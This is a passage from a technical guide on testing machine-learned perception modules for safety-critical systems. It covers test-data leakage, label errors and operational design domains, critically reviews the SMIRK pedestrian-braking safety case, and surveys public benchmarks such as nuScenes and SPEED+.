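Reweighting a balanced set also magnifies statistical noise, especially in the conditions where most driving happens. Two misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true miss rate from about 0.02% to 0.72%, and this slice has 70% of the weight. At the upper end, the overall estimate would be 1.03% instead of 0.67%.

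The cases within each slice must also be typical of that slice, but some testers deliberately choose cases that are not. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the independent test data to look for realistic ways to make the module fail. Sahu and Carlan treat a fall in the measured score as a sign that the added cases are good. Both are sensible ways to find faults, but no weighting can turn the result into a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such cases occur. A team therefore needs some cases sampled at random within each slice to estimate rates, and others chosen to find faults. It should score the two groups separately.

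### Three sets of data

Hawkins and colleagues divide the data into three sets. The developers train models and tune their settings on the development data, and use the internal test data to check each candidate and choose the best. A separate team runs the chosen model on the independent test set, which AMLAS calls verification data, only after the developers consider the model fit for release.

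Developers must not see the independent test set, even to learn from the network's failures on it. If they see an image that the network gets wrong, they can add it to the training data and obtain a network that gets it right. The new network may still fail on other images of the same kind, but the test can no longer reveal this because its example of the problem is now in the training data.

The more harm a module could cause if it failed, the more separate its testing should be from its development. For a low-risk medical module, it might be enough to take the test data from different patients. For a more critical one, Hawkins and colleagues suggest using data from different hospitals and testers from a different team or organisation. They also want a log of the steps taken to keep the test data from the developers.

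### How test data leak into training

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the module during development. Dividing the data in the wrong place often causes it, even if nobody looks at the test set.

Consecutive video images are too similar to split at random between training and testing. A camera that takes ten images a second on a car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres between images. If a team randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and the rest to testing, 96% of the test images will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can then score well by memorising training scenes that are nearly identical to the test scenes. Assigning each whole drive to either training or testing avoids this problem.

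Test data can fail to be independent of training data even when the two come from separate drives, if those drives pass the same place. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines networks that map the surrounding road from a car's cameras. In nuScenes, a public driving data set, about 80% of the validation samples and 85% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. When the networks were retrained on a new split, with training and test samples from different streets, one leading method's score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100.

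Two other results support the researchers' explanation that the networks had memorised the streets. With the original division, a network correctly drew a road edge that was not visible in any of its images. Training on four times as many images from the same drives also raised the validation score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by no more than 0.7 on the new one.

The original division of nuScenes suits the dataset's main purpose, detecting and tracking moving objects, because a parked van seen in one drive has usually gone by the next. Roads stay where they are, so the same division leaks badly when the task is mapping. What counts as leakage also depends on the ODD. A shuttle that will only follow one route can fairly be tested on that route, on days that its developers have not used. A car for sale across a country needs a test in unfamiliar towns, where the same mapping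 method averaged 21.4.

Medical data should be divided by patient. If one person's X-rays appear in both the training and test sets, a network may recognise that person's ribs and output the diagnosis it learned in training. Altered copies of an image cause the same problem. Hawkins and colleagues describe rotating each chest X-ray in steps of one degree, up to 15 degrees, to make a classifier robust to tilted images. A team that does this before dividing its data can end up testing on an image at 6 degrees after training on it at 5 and 7. The team should divide the data before making the copies.

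### What wrong labels do to a measured failure rate

Even an independent test set can have wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular data sets of images, text and sound, and had five people judge each flagged label that was checked. They estimated that 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Correcting the errors did not change the ranking of the models, but label errors still matter to a team that must meet a fixed threshold, because they can change a model's measured score.

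Labellers can make more kinds of error in object detection, because they can overlook an object entirely. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four well-known data sets, with at least 11 people judging each object. The original labels had omitted 11.1% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 41.5% in KITTI, both collections of street scenes. The KITTI figure overstates the labellers' errors, because the audit also counted objects in regions they had deliberately marked "don't care". When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, KITTI's missing labels fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of the original total.

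The choice of labels still determined which detector scored higher. A detector trained on KITTI's original labels scored 74.7 against those labels and 26.7 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some of the detections counted as false alarms were real objects that nobody had labelled. Expert reviewers found that the new labels still omitted between 3.8% and 11.6% of objects, depending on the data set.

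*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Even the best automatic methods for finding label errors overlooked up to 66% of them. Careful checking by hand is slow, because deciding whether a single box contained a pedestrian took about two minutes of annotators' combined time. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors even in driving data from leading commercial labelling firms, including some that could cause safety violations.

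*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) warns that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector for German roads. The detector must miss fewer than 0.2% of signs, and the team wants to be 99.99% confident of this. If the team tests it on 100,000 images of stop signs, it passes with fewer than 149 misses.

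That calculation assumes that every label is correct. Suppose that 0.1% of the images are labeled as containing a stop sign but don't contain one. A perfect detector would correctly report no sign in those 100 images, and the scoring software would count 100 misses. A real detector could then miss only 48 actual signs before failing. If 3.3% of the labels were wrong in this way, even a perfect detector would be scored as having 3,300 misses and would fail.

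The obvious remedy is to look again at every image that counted as a miss, which is cheap because there are few of them. But this corrects only the errors that count against the detector. People whom the labellers overlooked do the opposite, because the detector can miss them too without losing a point. If $u$ is the share of real pedestrians without a label, the true miss rate is

$$m=(1-u)\,m_{\text{labelled}}+u\,m_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

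Suppose 10% of pedestrians are unlabelled and the detector misses 0.1% of the labelled ones. The pedestrians labellers overlook tend to be small or half hidden, so the detector might well miss 20% of them. Its true miss rate would be about 2.1%, or 21 times the measured one. Without evidence about the unlabelled pedestrians, the team would have to assume that the detector misses all of them, so it could not claim a miss rate below 10%, even if it added more images labelled in the same way.

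The team therefore has to measure $u$, for example by having several people search a random sample of images from scratch, and include it in the claim. Kläs and colleagues point out that earlier methods for building safety cases, including AMLAS, have developers document flaws in the data. They similarly propose including the size of those flaws in the calculated failure rate. A target such as one miss in 100,000 encounters is far below the label error rates in any of these audits, so a team can't test for it with ordinary labels. It needs a second way to establish the correct answers, such as a staged scene in which the testers know where every person is.

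### Do the data represent the ODD?

Counting labelled combinations shows whether test data cover the listed conditions. Judging whether the data match the conditions of use is harder, particularly when those conditions depend on one another. For instance, an aircraft's safe landing speed varies with weather and visibility, and experts may be unable to write down every such relation in advance.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose working backwards from recordings. Each recorded state, such as a combination of altitude and speed, becomes a point in a space with one dimension per condition. Around each point $x_i$ the method places a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i$, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines them:

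$$\alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A new state $x$ counts as inside the ODD if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. The team uses held-out recordings to set the threshold so that the method wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid states, such as 10%. If the team knows that certain states lie outside the ODD, the method narrows the nearby bell curves until $\alpha$ is close to zero at those states.

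The method was tested on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODDs were known. Over 99% of the states it placed inside the ODD were actually inside. But at the 10% setting it recognised only 59% of the valid test states for the vertical version and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD. A simpler method, which draws the tightest convex boundary around all the recordings, wrongly accepted 55% of states in a region that had been removed from the vertical ODD. The new method wrongly accepted 4%, and only 0.6% once it had examples from that region.

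Deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data is useful for monitoring and finding gaps, but it is a poor way to decide what a module should be able to do. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes any dangerous states in the recordings and leaves out valid states that were never recorded. Reviewers should also check whether a team derived its ODD from the same recordings as its test set, because the test set would then cover the ODD almost by construction.

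The method is more informative when experts write the ODD independently. The team can then collect further data for states that the experts include but the recordings lack. States that appear only in the recordings indicate either a mistake in the ODD or use outside it. Neither comparison checks relevance, which still requires human judgement. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a team that uses hospital data from the United States for a system intended for Britain would have to explain how differences in patients, policies and equipment affect the data.

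### Conditions that nobody listed

A test set can cover every condition named in the test plan and still miss the ones that matter most. Houben and colleagues mention carnivals and cycling competitions as events that could lead a self-driving car into wrong predictions. If the plan doesn't list costumes, a test set could fill all 81 combinations in the crossing example without including any, so full coverage would not show whether the detector recognises people wearing them.

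Random sampling from real driving picks up unlisted conditions at their natural frequency, so a small sample will probably miss the rare ones. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a costume, a random sample of 1,000 encounters has less than a 10% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 encounters. Directed searches for failures can find such cases sooner, and the team can add each new condition to its list, but these searches cannot show that none are left.

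Another reply is to accept that the list is incomplete and protect the system while it runs. Sahu and Carlan recommend a runtime monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and stops the system from relying on the module's output. Houben and colleagues also consider such detection extremely important. But the monitor must itself be tested on unfamiliar inputs that somebody has to choose, and that selection can also be incomplete.

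Kläs and colleagues put a price on the unknown instead. Their stop-sign detector may end up outside its ODD when a car crosses into France or when Germany redesigns its signs. Since nobody can test every such case, they assume that the detector always fails there:

$$p_{\text{fail}}\le p_{\text{test}}\,(1-p_{\text{out}})+p_{\text{out}}$$

Here $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper limit on the miss rate that the test supports, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the probability that the car is outside the ODD. If $p_{\text{out}}$ is 0.05%, the test must show a miss rate of at most 0.15% instead of 0.2%, which cuts the misses allowed in 100,000 images from 148 to about 105.

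A team could treat unlisted conditions inside the ODD in the same way, and this seems the most honest of the replies because it makes ignorance count against the module. But it is hard to estimate how often these conditions occur. Kläs and colleagues base their $p_{\text{out}}$ on fleet records and pessimistic expert judgement, but there are no records of a condition nobody has thought of. The team can get a rough figure by having people review a random sample of real encounters and count those with some important feature missing from the list.

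## A complete example: emergency braking for pedestrians

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes a car for pedestrians on country roads. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) follows the AMLAS method from a single safety requirement to a full set of test results. The work is several years old and its detector is small by current standards, but it is still worth studying because the team published the requirements, code, test results and safety case. All the training data are public too, according to *SMIRK* (Socha, Borg and Henriksson). Outsiders can therefore check the team's conclusions, some of which do not hold up.

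The team ran SMIRK only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, forbids using it in a real vehicle.

### From one requirement to six objectives

SMIRK's one system safety requirement is that it must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The first hazard is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

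SMIRK decides whether to brake in several steps:

1. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep moving as they are.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data. Hand-written rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, since pedestrians do not fly.
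4. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full force.

The four-second trigger comes from an earlier pedestrian-detection system, and the team checked it against braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which explains the 80-metre range in most of the objectives. The range is a little short for someone running towards the car at 15 km/h, who would be 94 metres away when the trigger should fire.

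Once the trigger has fired, the learned module has to meet six performance objectives:

- It identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It produces at most one false positive per 1,000 images (0.1%) within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, taken at ten images a second, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
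- It places pedestrians within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

Four robustness objectives apply within 50 metres. The module must work in every situation in the ODD, and for pedestrians of any size and appearance in any upright pose. The team added size and appearance after a formal inspection of the requirements. None of the four objectives has a numerical target, so the team judged them by scoring the module on slices of the test data.

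The ODD covers very easy driving conditions. The car travels on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, through green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. People sitting or lying on the road are outside the ODD. Borg and colleagues kept the ODD this small so that they could produce a complete safety case, but AMLAS still required 34 items of documentation and evidence.

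### Checking the objectives against each other

A reviewer can check whether objectives are consistent before anyone collects data. Here the 7% miss rate and the five-image limit fit together badly. If the detector misses a pedestrian in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the chance of two or more misses in five images is

$$1-(1-p)^5-5p(1-p)^4$$

With $p=0.07$ this comes to about 4.2%, but the five-image objective allows only 1%. Meeting it requires a miss rate of about 3.3% or less. A detector could therefore meet the 7% objective comfortably and still fail the five-image one.

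A detector could still meet both requirements if it did much better on distant pedestrians than on near ones, because the 7% applies within 50 metres and the five-image limit within 80. But the accuracy objective also covers 80 metres, and if "accuracy" means the share of pedestrians found, it allows the same 7%.

Real images are also correlated. Roughly 7% of sequences would break the limit if the misses came in long runs, and none would if they were spread evenly, at one image in 14. The team could have avoided the problem by choosing the sequence limit first and deriving the miss rate for single images from it.

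### Building the data

The team generated all its images in the simulator, using eight virtual characters from the simulator's catalogue. Six are adults in casual, business-casual or business clothes, one man and one woman in each. The others are a boy and a male road worker. Every character goes through the same 616 scenarios:

| Movement | What varies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the left | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 starting distances | 280 |
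| Crossing from the right | 4 speeds × 7 angles × 10 starting distances | 280 |
| Moving along the road towards the car | 4 speeds × 7 sideways positions | 28 |
| Moving along the road away from the car | 4 speeds × 7 sideways positions | 28 |

The eight characters account for 4,928 scenarios. In another 100, a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crosses the road, each from two directions and at ten distances. These shapes represent all objects that are not pedestrians.

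Half of the characters are men, 37.5% are women and 12.5% are children. The team based this mix on pedestrian deaths in Sweden, where the shares are 57%, 31% and 12%, and then raised the share of women to reduce a possible gender bias.

A simulator removes most labelling errors because it already has a record of which pixels belong to the pedestrian, but the plan for the data can still have gaps. One of the team's data requirements is to include pedestrians at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues count this requirement as met, although the slowest speed in the grid is 1 metre per second and the data therefore include no stationary pedestrians.

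The team then divided the data by character:

| Data set | Characters | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Casual man, business-casual woman, business man | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone |
| Independent test | Business woman, boy, road worker | Cube, pyramid |

It put all of a character's images in the same set because little else changes between images. The road and fields are always the same, and only the clouds move, so splitting one character's images between sets would have caused leakage.

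This division is a fair test of whether the detector recognises people who are not in its training data. It does not test the detector in new places, because every character walks the same paths on the same road. The independent test set also has little variety for its size. Its 208,884 images come from 1,848 scenarios with pedestrians and 40 with shapes, and they show only three different people.

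### What the tests found

The detector reports a pedestrian when its confidence exceeds a threshold. The developers set this threshold to meet the false-positive limit of 0.1% on the development data, but the detector exceeded the limit on new data. Within 80 metres, its false-positive rate was 0.42% on the internal test data and 0.21% on the independent test set.

Many of these were real mistakes in which the detector, which had trained on cylinders, took some cones, spheres and pyramids for people. However, about half of the false positives on the independent test set were children. The team counted a detection as correct only if the area shared by the detector's box and the labelled box was at least half of the total area they covered. A badly fitting box around a distant child therefore counted as a false positive, although braking would have been the right response. Borg and colleagues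 found this scoring so confusing for newcomers that they recommend training project teams in it.

The safety cage, which was part of the design from the start, removed the mistakes about shapes by rejecting every shape in both test sets. The cage contains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned to do this on the development data, so it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold, the cage rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

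These are the results on the independent test set:

| Objective | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

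SMIRK met the other two objectives easily. The largest position error was 12.8 centimetres. In the system tests, the slowest image took 51.6 milliseconds to process, about half the 100 milliseconds available at ten images a second.

The accuracy figures understate the detector's performance because the team divided correct detections by all images, including those with nobody in them. Even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%.

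Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the table does not support this. The detector alone fails on false positives, and the detector with the cage fails on five-image sequences, so neither version meets all six objectives. The team recorded the 2.3% as a pass because it used a limit of 3%. The limit in its requirements is 1%, and the team gives no reason for the difference.

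The sequence result also shows that the misses cluster strongly. With the cage, SMIRK missed about 2% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses had been independent, only about 0.4% of sequences would have exceeded the limit.

### What the safety cage cost

On the internal test data, the cage cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13 and raised the number of missed pedestrians only from 173 to 193. On the independent test set, it cut false positives from 330 to 23, but misses within 50 metres, where the car has the least time to avoid a pedestrian, rose from 165 to 2,927. The developers had seen no sign of this problem in their own data.

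Most of the new misses involved the road worker. He is the only man in the independent test set, so the study's results for "male pedestrians" cover only him. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and SMIRK with the cage missed him in 2,600. For the business woman, the count rose only from 74 to 87. The difference matters because road workers are among the people most likely to be standing in the road in real traffic. The most likely explanation is that none of the three characters in the training data dressed like a road worker, so the autoencoder rebuilt him badly and the cage rejected him as unfamiliar.

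Nearly all of these misses were within 50 metres. The published counts imply that the test set has about 29,000 images of the worker at that range, so his miss rate there is about 9%. The 7% limit applies to all pedestrians together, and SMIRK passes because the other two characters bring the average down to 3.2%. This result does not seem to satisfy the objective that the module should identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult slice, but not for the worker. Within 80 metres, SMIRK found 99.4% of the children.

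Once the cage has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever the later images show. The team adopted this policy because the ODD never contains more than one object. A single bad image of a real pedestrian can therefore cancel braking for the whole encounter, so the miss rate per image may understate the danger considerably.

The team accepts this in the safety case because rejection leaves the driver in control. The argument is reasonable for a driver who is watching the road, and the team rated ghost braking as the harder hazard for a driver to correct. The argument is weaker for a driver who has come to rely on the system.

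### What the team changed

During development, Borg and colleagues added images of cylinders to the training data after finding that the detector could not otherwise tell pedestrians from simple shapes. They also changed the autoencoder's input from the whole image to only the area inside the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape. Using the whole image had worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road altered too little of it to stand out.

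The cage also proved unreliable at close range, where the training data had few examples. The team compared four minimum distances and switched the cage off for anything nearer than 10 metres.

AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, so that engineers working on the rest of the car can plan for the errors. SMIRK's log lists the cage's trouble at close range and two weaknesses of the detector. Beyond 80 metres, where the boy covers very few pixels, SMIRK missed him in about a quarter of the images. When a pedestrian was partly outside the picture, SMIRK missed 16% of the images without the cage and 22% with it. The log omits the problem with the road worker. Fixing it would not have been simple, because the catalogue supplied only one such character, and training the cage on him would have left the testers with no unfamiliar road worker.

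### Tests of the whole system

Borg and colleagues also drove the simulated car at pedestrians and shapes to see whether it would brake. For pedestrians, six conditions, including the character, the walking direction and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations, which they reduced to 25 tests. They reduced a similar grid for shapes to 13 tests. They then repeated all 38 tests with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

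SMIRK never braked for a shape. It started braking at the first possible image in all 25 original pedestrian tests, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 23 of them. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second before impact.

The other collision is more troubling. A woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away while it approached at 16 metres per second, and it hit her at 15.99. They would have met in just over a second, too soon for the car to stop. But braking hard for most of a second should slow a car by several metres per second, and the study does not explain why this one barely slowed.

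Both collisions counted as passes because the criterion required only that SMIRK start braking, and the system requirement allows for unavoidable collisions. If the criterion had also set a maximum impact speed, the tests would have shown whether the braking slowed the car enough.

The 25 tests cannot cover every pair of conditions, although Borg and colleagues say they do, because six characters and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. The gap matters because someone moved straight towards the car in only one test, and that test ended in the collision at nearly full speed.

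The system tests did not reveal the problem with the road worker either. He appeared in four of them, and SMIRK braked every time. If the cage wrongly rejected him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still have about a two-in-three chance of passing all four. Another four tests used the business man, who was in the training data, so they provide little evidence of how SMIRK handles pedestrians who weren't.

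### How much the example proves

Borg and colleagues argue that they have given sufficient evidence that SMIRK's learned module is safe within its ODD. A weakness in their argument is that the team set performance objectives without anyone stating what rate of collisions would be tolerable. The 93% accuracy threshold comes from an illustration in AMLAS, and the team adapted most of the other objectives from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. It checked the 93% threshold in a feasibility analysis and again in the system tests. Those checks can show that the threshold is achievable and that the simulated car usually stops in time, but without a tolerable collision rate to compare against, they cannot show that missing 7% of pedestrians is tolerable.

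The detector alone had so few misses within 50 metres that the cage could multiply them by almost 18 without exceeding the 7% limit. A limit derived from a risk budget would probably have been much stricter, and the team would have had to investigate.

The simulated world also left out most of what makes ghost braking hard to prevent. Nothing appears on SMIRK's road unless someone writes it into a script, and the simulations included no dogs, road signs or blowing plastic bags. Borg and colleagues regard how to specify such negative examples for simulated data as an open question. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, much simpler one, and accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. How far any simulator's results apply to real roads is a separate problem. The safety case also covers only the learned module, and RISE states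 that it assumes the rest of the development meets ISO 26262.

The study shows that a team other than the inventors of AMLAS can follow the method from beginning to end, although the inventors gave the team a workshop. It also shows the value of publishing the evidence, because anyone who saw only the verdict that SMIRK met its requirements could not have discovered the change from 1% to 3% or the cage's treatment of the road worker.

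Companies may be reluctant to repeat this with a real product. SMIRK's industrial partners worried so much about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The study does state that Semcon led the model's development and that the Infotiv engineers who led the independent testing had no part in it, but outsiders have little way to confirm this without the full record.

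## Public data sets used to test learned modules

The SMIRK team generated all its own test data. Many teams instead start with a public data set, a collection of labelled recordings with a scoring rule and often a leaderboard. Each set measures something fairly narrow, and a good score is useful to a safety team only if the team needs to measure the same thing.

### What each set can answer

nuScenes tests whether a module can find ordinary road users. The self-driving company now called Motional published it in 2019. It has 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner). The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects a detector finds with how well it estimates their position, size, direction and speed. An early detector scored 45, and the best now exceed 75. Waymo's perception data set has about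 twice as much driving, all from American cities.

In 2025, Waymo added a set to its public data for testing end-to-end modules, which plan a path directly from camera images. It has 4,021 segments showing rare situations, each of which makes up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. People rated several possible paths for each test situation, and a module scores well if its path is close to one they rated highly.

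NAVSIM takes moments from recorded city driving and simulates the planner's path for four seconds, while other road users move as they did in the recording. The score for a moment is zero if the planner causes a collision with another road user or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on progress, safety margin and comfort. The human drivers in the recordings score 94.8, an early learned planner scored 84, and several later ones exceed 90. A 2025 version adds generated views from positions the recorded car never occupied, to test whether a planner recovers from small errors.

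ACDC can be used to test whether a module still works in poor conditions. It has 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness, each paired with an image of the same place in good conditions. The pairing helps separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the place.

For rail, RailSem19 has 8,500 images taken from the front of trains and trams in 38 countries. OSDaR23 has far fewer scenes, all from Hamburg, but adds infrared, lidar and radar data. Neither shows many people on the track, a gap that RailGoerl24 (2025) addresses with 12,205 images from a German test centre. For runway approaches, LARD combines images rendered from Google Earth with labelled frames from real aircraft landings.

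The version of Camelyon17 in the WILDS collection of data sets tests whether a network can still detect tumours in small patches of lymph-node tissue when the patches come from a new hospital. The training patches come from three hospitals, the tuning patches from a fourth, and the test patches from a fifth. A standard network classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals correctly, but 70.3% of those from the fifth, where guessing would get 50%. Later methods exceed 90% at the fifth hospital.

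| Set | Size | Sensors | Conditions | Metric | Missing for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes | 6 cameras, 5 radars, lidar | Two cities; day, night, rain | Detection score | Snow; severity of misses |
| Waymo perception | 2,030 scenes | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | US cities; day and night | Average precision | Other countries; severity of misses |
| Waymo end-to-end | 4,021 segments | 8 cameras | Rare situations | Raters' preference | The effect of the car's own path |
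| NAVSIM | About 12,000 test moments | 8 cameras, lidar | Four cities | Planner score | Road users who react |
| ACDC | 4,006 images, plus pairs | 1 camera | Fog, night, rain, snow | Pixel overlap | Distance; consequences |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 100 and 327 images | Single cameras | Clear, snow; some night | Pixel and object scores | Frequency of each object |
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Single cameras | 38 countries | Pixel overlap | Distance; people on the track |
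| OSDaR23 | 45 short sequences | Cameras, infrared, lidar, radar | Hamburg, one month | None fixed | Other regions and seasons |
| LARD | About 17,000 images | Rendered and real cameras | Landing approaches | Average precision | Bad weather in the renderings |
| SPEED+ | 59,960 rendered, 9,531 laboratory | 1 camera | Diffuse light, direct sun | Pose error | Other targets; flight images |
| SHIRT | 2 trajectories | 1 camera | Diffuse light | Position and angle error | Direct sun; steering |
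| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | About 456,000 patches | Slide scanners | Five hospitals | Accuracy | Harm of a missed tumour |

### SPEED+: from renderings to a laboratory

A spacecraft sent to refuel or remove a dead satellite has to work out the satellite's pose (its position and orientation). Power is scarce, so designers favour a single camera. Nobody has a large collection of labelled photographs of such a target in orbit, so developers train on computer renderings. *SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) was designed to measure how much of its accuracy a network keeps when it moves from renderings to real images.

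The training part has 59,960 renderings of a satellite called Tango, a fifth of them reserved for tuning. The test images come from a room at Stanford where one robot arm held a half-size model of Tango and another held the camera. In the "lightbox" images, light boxes imitate sunlight reflected by the Earth, and in the "sunlamp" images, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight. The robots and a separate tracking system supply the true pose, accurate to within millimetres and a fraction of a degree at close range.

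The score for each image adds two errors:

$$E=\theta+\frac{\lVert\tilde t-t\rVert}{\lVert t\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the orientation error in radians, $t$ is the target's true position relative to the camera, and $\tilde t$ is the estimated position. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.1 could come from a 5.7-degree orientation error with a perfect position estimate, or from a position error of one metre at a distance of ten metres with a perfect orientation estimate. If both errors are below the laboratory's measurement accuracy, the image scores zero.

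Park and colleagues first trained existing networks on the renderings alone. The table gives their average orientation errors:

| Network | Training images | Renderings | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HigherHRNet | Renderings | 1.5° | 35° | 48° |
| KRN | Renderings | 3.7° | 45° | 81° |
| KRN | Laboratory | not tested | 6.2° | 5.3° |

KRN's average position error on the sunlamp images was 14.6 metres, although the physical model was never more than about 10 metres from the camera. In the last row, KRN trained on some of the laboratory images and was tested on the others, and it did almost as well as it had on renderings. The laboratory images therefore contain enough information to find the pose, and their labels are good enough to learn from. The errors in the first two rows come mostly from training without images of a physical model under real light.

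Laboratory images are only a substitute for images taken in orbit. Park and colleagues also had 25 photographs of the real Tango in flight, and KRN's scores on them were, encouragingly, distributed much like its laboratory scores. But randomising the satellite's texture during training had different effects on position error in the laboratory and in flight. It cut KRN's average position error on both kinds of laboratory image, from 2.25 to 1.06 metres on lightbox and from 14.6 to 1.3 metres on sunlamp, but raised it from 2.6 to 4.1 metres on the flight photographs. Orientation error, however, fell much more on the flight photographs than on the laboratory images. Twenty-five images are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that an improvement in the laboratory will carry over to orbit.

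The team also removed 209 of the 3,000 planned sunlamp images by hand, some because the editing had failed to hide the robot arm and others because the glare was too strong for a person to judge the pose even roughly. Removing them is sensible for a competition, but a spacecraft can't discard its worst images. An acceptance test would therefore have to keep the worst images and check that the module reports that it has no reliable answer.

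### Early and current scores

The European Space Agency (ESA) and Stanford ran a competition on the SPEED+ data set from October 2021 to March 2022. The baseline on ESA's lightbox leaderboard scored 2.57, with an average orientation error of 126 degrees, which is what random guessing would give. Eleven of the 36 teams had errors above 120 degrees. The winner, TangoUnchained, scored 0.073, which according to *FastPose-ViT* (2025) means errors of about 3.2 degrees and 10 centimetres.

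Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay (2026), in *DOPER*, published in November, compare their own system with earlier ones:

| System | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained, lightbox winner | 0.073 | 0.090 |
| lava1302, sunlamp winner | 0.165 | 0.059 |
| EagerNet | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| DOPER, trained on renderings only | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| DOPER, after adapting to the test images | 0.047 | 0.058 |

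The best lightbox error has roughly halved since the competition, while the best sunlamp error has hardly changed. The winner of each category came third in the other, so success under one kind of light was a poor predictor of success under the other, even with the same model in the same room.

The last two rows both come from DOPER but measure different things. To adapt, DOPER estimates the pose in each unlabelled laboratory image, keeps the high-confidence estimates, and trains on labels derived from them, together with the renderings. It then repeats the process with the improved network. DOPER is scored on the same images it adapts to, which the competition's rules allowed because the true poses stay hidden.

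The adapted score applies to a mission only if the spacecraft already has thousands of pictures of its target and time to retrain. Park and colleagues point out that a real spacecraft typically has no pictures until it arrives. The network SPNv2, from *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation across Domain Gap* (2022), is closer to these conditions because it trains on renderings alone and uses images of the target only once they would be available in operation. For a first approach, the relevant lightbox score is DOPER's 0.123, which is 2.6 times the adapted score.

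*Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting two separate results, one for unseen conditions and another after the module has been given a fixed amount of data from the new setting. An acceptance file should also report these results separately.

### When test images become training images

Some researchers have gone further and trained on the laboratory labels. In *Bridging the Synthetic-Real Gap*, Singh, Chenni and colleagues (2025) moved 250 or 500 labelled images from each laboratory set into training and kept 2,200 sunlamp and 6,200 lightbox images for testing. When trained only on renderings, their network had an orientation error of 76 degrees on the sunlamp images. Adding 250 laboratory images reduced the error to 11.6 degrees, and adding 500 reduced it to 7.8 degrees.

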